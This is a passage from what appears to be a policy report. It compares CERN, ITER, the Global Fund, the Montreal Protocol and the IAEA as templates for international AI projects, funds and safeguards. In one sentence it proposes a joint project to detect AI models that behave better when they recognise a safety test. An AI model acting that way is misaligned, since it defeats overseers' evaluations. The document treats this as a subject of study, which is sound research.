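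The need for unanimity has delayed formal approval of the current plan. The Council endorsed its "overall approach" in November 2024, according to ITER (2024), and the members now use it as their working plan. But the European Court of Auditors reported in September 2025 that the Council had not formally approved it. The auditors warned that Euratom and France may be unable to finance their higher contributions, and that members may refuse to extend the treaty, which expires in 2042. The plan runs until 2059, but even the longest extension the treaty allows would end in 2052, so all seven members would have to ratify an amendment to the treaty.

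ITER's recent performance is better. ITER (2025) reports schedule and cost indices above 1.0 for both 2024 and 2025. The schedule index divides the value of completed work by the value of the work planned for that date, and the cost index divides the value of completed work by its actual cost. A team that planned €100 million of work, completed €105 million and spent €100 million would score 1.05 on both. These scores are encouraging, but they measure progress against a plan that ITER proposed only in 2024, after abandoning its previous dates.

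The same features that slow ITER down also help keep its members together. A country that makes a unique component is hard to replace, and a member that leaves must still pay its share of construction. Russia has kept its role despite EU sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported, and all seven members attended the Council's meeting in June 2026, according to ITER (2026). In November 2024, by contrast, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, which had never been a member. Contributions in kind may be worth some of the extra cost for a project that needs rivals to keep working together for decades.

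### When states can share a project

CERN has benefited from a goal its scientists can agree on. Physicists argued about which collider to build, but they all wanted to study the same particles and could compare the designs by what each would measure. The Council could then concentrate on money. ITER shows that such agreement is not enough by itself, because its members also had a detailed, agreed design before they signed the treaty.

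States also have more reason to accept a joint council's decisions when none of them can afford the machine alone. The United States tried to build a larger collider than the LHC by itself, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion, and many American physicists later worked at CERN. CERN's structure did not prevent the LHC from going over budget and starting about three years later than first planned. But CERN could deal with these problems through its own budget and management, without renegotiating which parts each country would supply.

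Finally, sharing is easier when the results have little immediate commercial or military value. The Higgs boson has no commercial use, so CERN's members lose little by publishing what they learn about it. Fusion was also far from commercial use when the ITER treaty was signed, but companies and governments now expect to make money from it. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the European Commission published a strategy to commercialise fusion. The Commission wants the rules and financing that companies need to build the first European plants to be in place by 2034, five years before ITER is due to use deuterium and tritium. The auditors fear that competing projects elsewhere could make ITER less relevant. An AI laboratory modelled on CERN would face this difficulty from the start, because companies already sell the technology and armed forces already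 want it.

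## Proposals for joint AI projects in the public interest

Some joint AI projects would compete with companies less directly than a shared laboratory would. States could also pay for safety research, pool their computing power, build open models and data sets, or set up a fund that helps poorer countries use AI. These projects differ in cost and in how much technical information rivals would have to show one another.

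### Joint safety research

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023 would hire leading researchers and engineers to make advanced models more reliable and harder to misuse. Every developer benefits from a better safety method, whoever pays for it, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Joint funding avoids this problem. Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the project, since attitudes to AI risk vary around the world. Membership should broaden later so that developers everywhere recognise and use the results.

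The project would need access to companies' models, but how much would depend on the research. Researchers testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks can send it questions over the internet, as a customer would. Researchers studying how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour need its weights, which are what a competitor would most like to steal. Ho and colleagues point out that this research may not require the newest models, so companies could share the weights of older ones. They also suggest that safety researchers at AI companies hold second posts at the project, so that the project does not draw them away from the companies building the models.

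Rivals have gone some way towards agreeing on what they could study together. In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to update the Singapore Consensus on priorities for technical safety research. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes. They identified "areas of mutual interest", in which competitors lose little by cooperating:

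- thresholds for unacceptable risk, such as a test result that obliges a developer to take extra precautions
- methods for evaluating models, and standards for managing their risks
- reports of serious incidents
- ways to verify a promise, for example hardware that lets a company or a state prove that it is complying without revealing its technology

The contributors gave two main reasons for companies to share AI safety work. First, most of it offers hardly any competitive advantage, and Boeing and Airbus already share safety information although they compete for orders. Second, an AI accident can harm people in other countries or make the public distrust the products of careful companies as well as careless ones. The contributors made an exception for sensitive intellectual property, so companies could still keep their best training methods secret.

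The agreement is better evidence of scientists' views than of their employers' views. The Consensus has no budget and doesn't oblige any company or government to share anything. Some safety research is also dangerous to publish. For instance, researchers retrain open models to cause harm so they can measure how much damage the models could do, and a full account of the method would help an attacker. The contributors also acknowledged that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. A joint project can't prevent such incidents unless standards or incentives make companies use its findings.

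### A shared frontier laboratory

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for quite different plans. In April 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers used it for the European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, a facility for academics. According to Science|Business, the advisers worried that private technology companies dominated AI research, and wanted to help scientists build AI tools for their own work. *CERN for AI*, a plan from the think tank CFG, is more ambitious. It aims to invent trustworthy AI in Europe, and argues that competing in large general-purpose models is too expensive for Europeans to attempt separately.

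By late 2026 the nearest thing to such a laboratory was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too slow to pay off for venture capital and too demanding for universities. The launch came later than planned. In January, *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that what appears to be the same project, then called European Frontier AI, would start in late March. The laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

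EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The governments plan to contribute mainly computing time, with 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI models. At CERN, the member states provide most of the money and therefore control the programme. EFAI's private partners supply most of the cash announced so far, so they may have considerable influence even if governments hold the votes.

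The formal arrangements depend on the EU approving a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form through which at least three member states can run a joint project. EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). The consortium's statutes will matter more than the committee if they determine who can approve or stop a research programme.

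EFAI is only partly a public-interest project. It promises open science, but its founders also want to keep talented researchers in Europe and create European technology companies. Its planned research topics included AI agents and reinforcement learning, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. Companies already invest heavily in both, so EFAI will have to show that it pursues ideas they would neglect.

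In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a much larger project. The United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at heavily protected sites. They would begin with a pilot, increase the investment if it went well, bring in the remaining projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would be a major incentive to join. Belfield argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by a single company or country.

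Belfield assumes that frontier training will become too expensive for almost everyone. By 2030, the largest training run might need a five-gigawatt data centre and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computation. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train suggests this is already happening to some extent. A joint laboratory would then find it harder to absorb its rivals, because a company could stay near the frontier without the laboratory's chips.

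### Pooled computing

States can also share computers and let others decide what to build on them. In April 2025 the European Commission published a plan for AI "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which companies would build with public support. The Commission said they were inspired by "the ambition that underlies CERN" (AIwire, 2025).

The European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, describes a €30 billion call with only about €1 billion committed. The Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU is offering €10 billion. On either figure, most of the €30 billion would have to come from elsewhere. The chips would be American, as Stan notes, which leaves the project exposed to American export controls.

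Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the EU's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs. The comparison with CERN is misleading in one respect, because CERN's Council chooses a scientific programme and then pays for the machine it requires, while a data centre has no programme of its own. Whoever allocates the data centre's computing time therefore directs the research.

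The Frontier AI Grand Challenge shows how public bodies can set an AI project's goal and choose the team while leaving the design to that team. The European Commission and EuroHPC, the joint body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, opened the competition in February 2026. They offered a single winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Applicants had to propose a model that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks.

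Projects that pool computing also have to decide who counts as a member. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* warned that Switzerland, which hosts the original CERN, might have only a limited role because it is outside the EU.

### Open models and data sets

EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, won the Grand Challenge. It plans to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. Anyone could then run and adapt the model, including speakers of languages with small markets, such as Maltese and Estonian.

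Researchers at three Swiss public institutions, EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, have built an open model called Apertus. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton made version 1.5 available in Lumo, its AI assistant for consumers. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*, writes that this gives the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time. Apertus is a national project, but it shows that a public team can build a usable model without owning a consumer business.

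Data sets are even cheaper. Current AI, a non-profit launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, supports open data and tools for purposes such as health and education. It started with $400 million in commitments from the French government, foundations and companies, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. No treaty fixed France's contribution or gave other states a vote. Such an arrangement is quick to set up, but a government that disagrees with the priorities can stop paying.

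### A fund instead of a laboratory

A body can direct money without running research itself, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has done since 2002. Ho and colleagues name the Global Fund as a possible model for their proposed Frontier AI Collaborative, which would widen access to advanced AI.

1. Governments, foundations and companies pledge money, normally for three years at a time.
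2. The fund's staff calculate how much each eligible country can apply for, mainly from its burden of disease and its income.
3. A committee in the country, which includes officials, charities and people affected by the diseases, writes a proposal.
4. Independent experts review the proposal, and the Board approves the grant.
5. A ministry or charity spends the money, and a separate firm checks its work for the fund.

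The Board has twenty voting members. Ten represent donor governments, companies and foundations, and ten represent developing countries, charities and affected communities. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority in both groups, so neither group can impose a programme or spend the money without the other's consent. This differs from CERN, where each state has one vote, and from most voluntary funds, where large donors have the final word.

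A country might apply to an AI fund for computing time and engineers to build a tool that answers farmers' spoken questions in Hausa. The fund could also buy access to commercial models in bulk, at a lower price than a small health ministry would get.

Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, has used another method, the advance market commitment, in which donors promise to buy a product that does not yet exist or is in short supply if it meets a specification. Donors committed $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, and manufacturers agreed to a long-term price cap in return. An AI fund could similarly promise to pay for a speech model that reaches a set accuracy in ten African languages. The developer would bear the risk of failure and could keep ownership of the model, but would have to supply it at the agreed price.

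In 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body recommended a global fund for AI. The fund would accept money and donated computing from public and private sources, and an independent governing body would oversee it. It would help developers in countries without enough computing to train or adapt models, and would support data sets and testing tools. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named a target of $3 billion. The cooperation projects planned for the new AI organisation in Shanghai could serve some of the same countries.

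Even successful funds depend on how much donors are willing to give. The Global Fund asked for $18 billion at its latest pledging round, but donors had promised only $11.3 billion by the end of the summit in November 2025. The benefits of an AI fund would also be harder to demonstrate, because it would have no counts of vaccinated children or treated patients to report. Ho and colleagues warn that access to a model is of little use without electricity, internet connections, training and local businesses that can build on it. They doubt that an AI body would promote development better than existing programmes. A fund that also paid for training and infrastructure would have a better chance than one that only handed out subscriptions.

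### Who chooses, who owns and what stays secret

Several governments could set up a joint project to detect AI models that behave better when they recognise a safety test. Their council would choose this goal and set a budget. A scientific committee, including researchers from AI companies, would then rank the proposals from research teams, and the director would run the work. To protect the committee's independence, members would have to recuse themselves from ranking their own employer's proposals.

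Companies would keep ownership of the models they lent. The project would own its testing software and could release it free of charge, but it would have to keep the test questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It might disclose a serious weakness only to the developer and national regulators until it was fixed. Ho and colleagues suggest that the project publish findings that improve safety, while members jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. This would give governments a reason to join and pay, but non-members would not receive everything.

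A shared frontier laboratory would face much harder choices, because its main result would be the model. If the laboratory published the weights, every member would benefit, but so would criminals and hostile governments. If it kept them private, its council would have to decide which ministries, companies and foreign researchers could use the model, and for what. Members with large armed forces would probably want exceptions. CERN's founders avoided most of these problems by excluding military work and publishing the results, but a general-purpose model can be useful to an army even if nobody designed it for military use.

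### The money compared

Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on data centres, equipment and other long-lived assets in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together, these plans come to roughly $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. The table shows how long the four companies would take to spend as much as each public or joint effort, with euros converted at $1.14.

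| Effort | Amount | Equivalent spending by the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI, commitments at launch | $400 million | 5 hours |
| EFAI, private commitment for five years | €800 million | 11 hours |
| CERN, one year's budget | About €1.5 billion | 20 hours |
| UN fund for AI, target | $3 billion | A day and a half |
| Global Fund, November 2025 pledges for three years | $11.3 billion | Five and a half days |
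| EU gigafactories, full amount of the call | €30 billion | 17 days |

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the companies' figures include warehouses and the computers that serve their customers. A research laboratory would not need either. Computing time is a better guide to what EFAI could build. Its 100 million GPU hours a year equal about 11,400 chips running without a break, or just over a tenth of one planned gigafactory. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable assumption for a modern AI chip, the yearly total is:

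100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

EFAI could therefore train one model a year on the scale of most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would use about 70% of the year's computing time, leaving about 30% for all of EFAI's experiments, which also need a lot of computation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than EFAI could perform in all five years of its planned computing time. EFAI could do more computation in that time with newer chips, and less with the older chips in public supercomputers.

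At this level of funding, a joint laboratory can't match the leading companies' whole range of models or serve hundreds of millions of users. Belfield's allied project would need a budget many times CERN's. But current funding could pay for new evaluation methods, safety research on existing models, data sets in neglected languages, mid-sized open models and an access fund large enough to be useful. Because new ideas do not always require the largest computers, a laboratory such as EFAI might still make an important discovery if it concentrated on a few methods that companies had overlooked.

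### Racing, dangerous knowledge and duplication

Critics worry that a shared laboratory would speed up the race to build more powerful AI by adding another ambitious developer, and that a laboratory limited to American allies could push China to spend more. Ho and colleagues cautiously suggest that a capable neutral coalition might reduce the pressure to race by making it less disastrous for any one state to fall behind. Belfield replies that a single project could replace several competing ones. Both arguments depend on who joins. A laboratory that absorbed the leading companies could set a common pace, but EFAI leaves them all in place and aims to make Europe more competitive, so it is more likely to speed up the race than to slow it.

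Open models carry the most serious risk of spreading harmful abilities. The Singapore Consensus estimated that they were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the task, and warned that users can remove many of their safeguards. Removing dangerous material from the training data is currently the hardest protection to undo, so a public project could make it a condition of funding. For more powerful systems, Ho and colleagues suggest keeping the weights secure and possibly excluding states that are likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes. Such restrictions make the project safer but less universal, and the excluded states would include some of those that most want access.

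Governments also risk paying for something companies would have built anyway. Supporters of public projects reply that companies neglect small languages, charge prices that many countries can't afford, and restrict access to their models to protect trade secrets. This is a strong argument for data sets and an access fund, and a reasonable one for safety research whose benefits no company can keep to itself. It is weaker for a general-purpose European model, because several companies already release capable open models that a public team could adapt to Europe's languages for much less money. Governments may still want their own model in case foreign suppliers cut them off, but that would mainly benefit the governments that own it.

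## The ozone treaty and the nuclear agency: several mandates under one treaty

Most of the bodies described so far have one main job. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has three. Expert panels assess the evidence, governments use their findings to tighten binding limits, and a fund helps developing countries pay for the changes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes nuclear safety standards, inspects nuclear material and helps countries use nuclear technology. Both have existed long enough to show what happens when one treaty contains several mandates.

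### Panels, limits and a fund

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In the early 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage it. The Vienna Convention of 1985 provided for research but did not require anyone to use less CFCs. The Montreal Protocol added limits on production and consumption, and every UN member state has joined it.

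The assessment mandate is in Article 6, which requires the parties to review the limits at least every four years on the basis of "available scientific, environmental, technical, and economic information", according to a paper from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which runs the treaty's secretariat. Three expert panels prepare these reviews. One studies the ozone layer, another the effects of ultraviolet radiation, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) examines substitutes and their costs. Governments decide who sits on the panels and what the panels study, but they do not approve the reports line by line, as they do with IPCC summaries.

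Article 2(9) allows governments to act on the panels' findings by adjusting the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. Under the procedure in UNEP's *Article 2*, the secretariat sends out a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Governments must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can vote. An adjustment then needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. If 110 developing countries and 40 others voted, it would need 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from the others. The developing countries could therefore reach two-thirds by themselves and still lose. The 1987 text favoured the largest users of the chemicals by requiring the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of total consumption (UNEP reproduces the amendment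 that removed this rule).

An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the official notice and binds every party, including those that opposed it. No parliament has to ratify it. A state cannot opt out, as it can from an ICAO standard, except by leaving the Protocol, which takes a year. Governments have so far made adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote probably helps them agree, because a single government knows it cannot block an adjustment indefinitely.

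This power does not cover new chemicals. Adding one requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In September 2007 the Protocol had 191 parties, but only 132 had ratified the latest amendment, agreed in 1999, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007).

The third mandate belongs to the Multilateral Fund, which governments created in 1990. Its legal basis is Article 10. The fund pays developing countries' agreed "incremental costs", the extra costs of complying. For example, if a factory's normal new equipment would cost $1 million and the ozone-safe version costs $1.4 million, the fund could pay the $400,000 difference. Richer countries contribute roughly in proportion to their UN dues. An Executive Committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries approves the spending.

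Governments agree on the fund's budget every three years. It was $440 million for 2000 to 2002 and $965 million for 2024 to 2026. TEAP estimates the amount needed, so the experts who assess substitutes also inform the budget for adopting them. TEAP (2026) estimated the amount for the next period in May.

### One tightening, from recommendation to factory

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do, so companies adopted them as a temporary replacement in air conditioners and insulating foam. HCFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Under the rules in force in early 2007, developed countries had until 2030 to stop using them and developing countries until 2040.

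In 2006 governments asked TEAP to study an earlier end date. It recommended a faster phase-out, but one of its experts acknowledged that it had not examined how cost-effective the alternatives were. Governments submitted six proposals for new limits and met in Montreal from 17 to 21 September 2007. Kuwait called a faster phase-out unrealistic, and China cited a lack of alternatives and the economic costs. Argentina and Brazil supported faster cuts but wanted a legal link between the new limits and the money to meet them.

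The talks also stalled on the baseline, the level of use from which countries would measure their cuts. A later baseline favoured developing countries because their use was still growing. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that these countries got the later baseline, the average of 2009 and 2010, in return for larger cuts. Governments reached the agreement by consensus, as EPA's *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer* notes, so they did not need a vote to tighten the controls. The agreement took effect in May 2008.

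| Cut in HCFC production and consumption by | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 75% | None |
| 2013 | – | Freeze at the baseline |
| 2015 | 90% | 10% |
| 2020 | 100%, except 0.5% for servicing equipment until 2030 | 35% |
| 2025 | – | 67.5% |
| 2030 | – | 100%, except an average of 2.5% for servicing until 2040 |

UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* contains these steps and a promise that the fund would give developing countries "stable and sufficient" money to meet them. The promise was essential for China, which makes about 90% of the world's HCFCs.

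In July 2010 the fund's committee approved converting a factory line at the Chinese company Guangdong Meizhi to make compressors that run on propane, which does not harm the ozone layer. The line could make 1.83 million compressors a year, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Chinese R-290 retrofitting project*. Midea, an air-conditioner maker in the same group, converted a line that produced 200,000 units a year. Engineers developed the compressors and air conditioners together so that they would work well as a system (UNEP and UNIDO's *Demonstrating the Feasibility of R-290 based AC Manufacturing*, 2014). Midea invested over $7 million in its line (Cooling Post's *Midea wins award for R290 air conditioners*).

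The committee later approved much larger grants. In July 2011 it agreed to give China $265 million to reduce its use of HCFCs by 2015 (IISD (2011)). In April 2013 it approved $95 million over four years to reduce China's HCFC production, and the fund would verify China's progress before awarding more (UNEP (2013)).

The World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018) reports the results of a $168 million project funded with part of this money. Sixty foam companies received grants to change their equipment, and nine contracts paid producers to close capacity. The foam companies stopped using 11,383 tonnes of one HCFC, and China met both the 2013 freeze and the 10% cut in 2015. In December 2016 the fund approved another $500 million for the second stage. Producers would receive a fixed sum for each kilogram of production they gave up, and an independent consultant would check the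 totals every year.

The first required cut in developing countries came more than seven years after the agreement in Montreal. The money also didn't guarantee lasting compliance. China had received grants to end CFC production as well, but in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that worldwide emissions of CFC-11, a banned foam chemical, had been rising since about 2012. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Scientists could detect the illegal production because monitoring stations in other countries measured the gas that escaped into the air.

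### What the IAEA's Statute makes binding

The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, took effect in 1957. It requires the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. The same treaty therefore requires the agency to both promote and control nuclear technology, but gives it little power over states that have not accepted further obligations.

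| Function | Basis in the Statute | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Article III.A.6 | The IAEA in its own work, and states in projects that use its assistance; other activities only at a state's request |
| Safeguards, the checks against military use | Articles III.A.5 and XII | States that receive assistance for a project or have accepted safeguards in a separate agreement |
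| Technical cooperation | Articles III and XI | States that receive help with a project, which must promise not to use it for military purposes |
| Regular budget | Article XIV | All members |

The IAEA's safety standards cover matters such as reactor design, radiation doses and waste. The strictest standards use "shall" and the detailed guides use "should". For most reactors, even the "shall" standards have no legal force until a government adopts them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a separate treaty from 1994, requires its parties to have a safety law and a regulator, but they answer only to one another, at review meetings. IAEA teams also review a country's regulator when its government invites them.

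Safeguards bind states much more firmly because of another treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It requires all its members except the five recognised nuclear powers to place all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, each through its own agreement with the agency. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular facilities. The five nuclear powers decide which of their civilian facilities the agency may inspect.

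Inspectors begin with accounts. A facility operator records all the uranium and plutonium that enters and leaves, and the inspectors compare the records with their own measurements:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104.8 kg, they must work out whether the missing 0.2 kg is within the instruments' normal error. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agency also checks the design of facilities and takes environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work (Völkerrechtsblog).

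This system developed slowly. *International AI Institutions* cites critics who point out that the agency adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the NPT in 1968, and gained its strongest inspection tools in 1997. The 1997 change followed the discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while inspectors were checking the material it declared. The 1997 model agreement, called the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but each state must agree to it separately.

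If inspectors report a violation, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors decides whether the state has broken its agreement. The Board can stop assistance and report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. The agency itself cannot force a state to comply. In 1992, for example, the agency's measurements showed that North Korea's account of its plutonium was wrong. The Board reported the country to the Security Council the following year, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

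The technical cooperation programme helps countries with tasks such as treating cancer with radiation and controlling insects by releasing sterilised males. Members fund it mainly through voluntary contributions, whereas the regular budget covers most of the cost of safeguards.

### Arguments for combining mandates

The best argument for a combined treaty is that evidence can lead directly to rules. Under the Protocol, TEAP's reports go to the same governments that can change the limits, and Article 2(9) requires them to base adjustments on the assessments. The 2007 case shows that this connection works, although governments still had to bargain over dates and money with TEAP's technical evidence in hand. The IPCC has no such connection, since new climate obligations require separate negotiations. But climate policy affects far more of the economy, so the institutional difference can explain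 only part of the ozone treaty's greater success.

Money also makes countries more willing to accept rules. China and India refused to join the Protocol in its original form and joined only after the 1990 decision to create the fund. Article 5 of the Protocol reflects this bargain, stating that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on financial help and technology transfer. Under a similar bargain in the NPT, countries give up nuclear weapons but keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Only about thirty countries operate nuclear power plants, so for most IAEA members, cancer treatment or better crops are a more immediate reason to support the agency than electricity.

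Withholding assistance is less effective as a punishment. In March 2007 the IAEA's Board suspended 22 of 55 projects in Iran, after the Security Council imposed sanctions over the country's nuclear programme, and Iran continued to enrich uranium. The projects were worth far less to Iran's government than the nuclear programme. An AI body would have the same problem if it tried to influence a leading AI power by withholding training courses or computing time.

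### Arguments for keeping them apart

Assessors may lose their independence when their findings have direct consequences. Many TEAP experts come from industry, because industry knows the most about substitutes. In 2005 governments put off a Canadian proposal for rules on disclosing the experts' interests, and they did not adopt full conflict-of-interest guidelines until 2012. Funding can also be a source of pressure. In 2007 Switzerland asked for funding for the TEAP committee that reviews exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. The United States, which had the largest exemptions, opposed the request, and Switzerland withdrew it. These examples don't show that anyone changed a finding, but governments that dislike an assessment can make the work harder.

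The IAEA has shown that assessors in a combined body can still contradict their largest donor. In March 2003 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi weapons programme, although the United States was about to invade partly on the ground that one existed. Such independence does not make the agency's findings less contentious. On 12 June 2025 its Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iran accused the agency of providing a pretext for the attack and suspended cooperation with it.

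A second danger is that a body that promotes a technology will regulate it too gently. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each country to separate its nuclear regulator from any organisation that promotes nuclear energy, yet the IAEA, which serves as the convention's secretariat, does both jobs. In 2007 an IAEA team judged Japan's regulator effectively independent, although it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan created a separate regulator only after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In 2013 Switzerland proposed stricter rules for reactors under the convention, but the United States and others objected, and in 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The Japanese case is stronger evidence of the danger than the Swiss one, because governments with large nuclear industries would probably have resisted stricter rules in any organisation.

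Promotion can also conflict with safeguards. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that Iran, Syria, Sudan and Cuba together received about $55 million in technical cooperation between 1997 and 2007. In 2008 the Board approved a study for a Syrian nuclear power plant while inspectors were investigating whether Syria had secretly built a reactor. The Statute forbids the agency to attach political conditions to its help, which makes it hard to refuse a country that is suspected of a breach but has not yet been found in breach.

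Critics of combined bodies worry that one dispute will block all of a body's work, which has happened less often than one might expect. Disagreement over methyl bromide forced the ozone treaty's parties to hold extra meetings in 2004 and 2005, but did not prevent the HCFC agreement in 2007. Funding is more vulnerable to disputes. When governments added HFCs, another group of refrigerants, to the treaty in 2016, they asked the fund's committee to write funding guidelines within two years (UNEP), and it missed the deadline. At the IAEA, the United States suspended its participation for about five months in 1982 and 1983 after the General Conference rejected Israel's credentials. Völkerrechtsblog considers deadlock a frequent result of members' differing interests.

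The ozone treaty has handled several mandates better than the IAEA, partly because it gives each job to a different group. Panels write the assessments, the meeting of all parties sets the limits, and the Executive Committee spends the money. At the IAEA, one Director General manages promotion, safety and safeguards, and one Board oversees them all. An AI treaty could therefore link the three mandates without giving them to the same officials. It would still need rules to protect the panels from governments, which choose the panels' members and questions.

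### What could work for AI

The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure is the easiest feature to copy. If better training methods made an AI treaty's compute threshold outdated, governments could lower it without asking every parliament to ratify the change. A new duty, such as opening data centres to inspectors, would still need an amendment. However, the ozone treaty's adjustments take at least a year, because they require six months' notice and take effect six months after they are adopted. Some researchers want to review the compute threshold every couple of months, so an AI treaty would need much shorter periods for technical changes.

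The double majority would be harder to adapt. It works for ozone because both groups of states are large. If an AI treaty required separate majorities of the states with frontier developers and of all other states, the first group might contain little more than the United States and China. In a group of two, a majority requires both members, so each would have a veto.

Substitutes also existed for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A foam factory could switch to another chemical and keep selling foam, and the fund could calculate the extra cost. A dangerous frontier model has no harmless substitute with all the same abilities, because some of the abilities that make it valuable also make it dangerous. The fund's method would better suit narrower costs, such as those of setting up a regulator or a testing laboratory in a poorer country, with later payments depending on verified results.

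AI does have few suppliers, as ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear technology do. China had only 28 original HCFC producers, so it was practical to give each one a quota. Belfield points out that parts of the AI chip supply chain are even more concentrated than the nuclear industry. Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three companies, while each type of equipment under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would both promote AI and apply safeguards, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, backed by an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that comply. This plan, like Belfield's joint laboratory, would be weaker if frontier training came to need fewer chips.

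Inspectors could count chips much as they count fuel rods, but they would not learn from the count what the chips had computed. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. Models are harder still, because the accounting equation has no equivalent for them. Stealing plutonium reduces the plant's stock, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place. Monitoring stations like those that detected CFC-11 would not help either, because secret training releases nothing into the air that a neighbouring country can measure. For such reasons, Stewart, an expert cited in *International AI Institutions*, thinks AI cannot have IAEA-style safeguards. Stewart sees a better precedent in the agency's advisory missions on the physical protection of nuclear material, which assess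 how well a country has prepared.

The nuclear bargain is also a poor political model for an AI treaty. The NPT places its strictest checks on countries without nuclear weapons and leaves the five recognised nuclear powers largely free to choose what inspectors see. An AI treaty on the same pattern would inspect the countries with the least advanced models and exempt the United States and China, where most of the danger arises.

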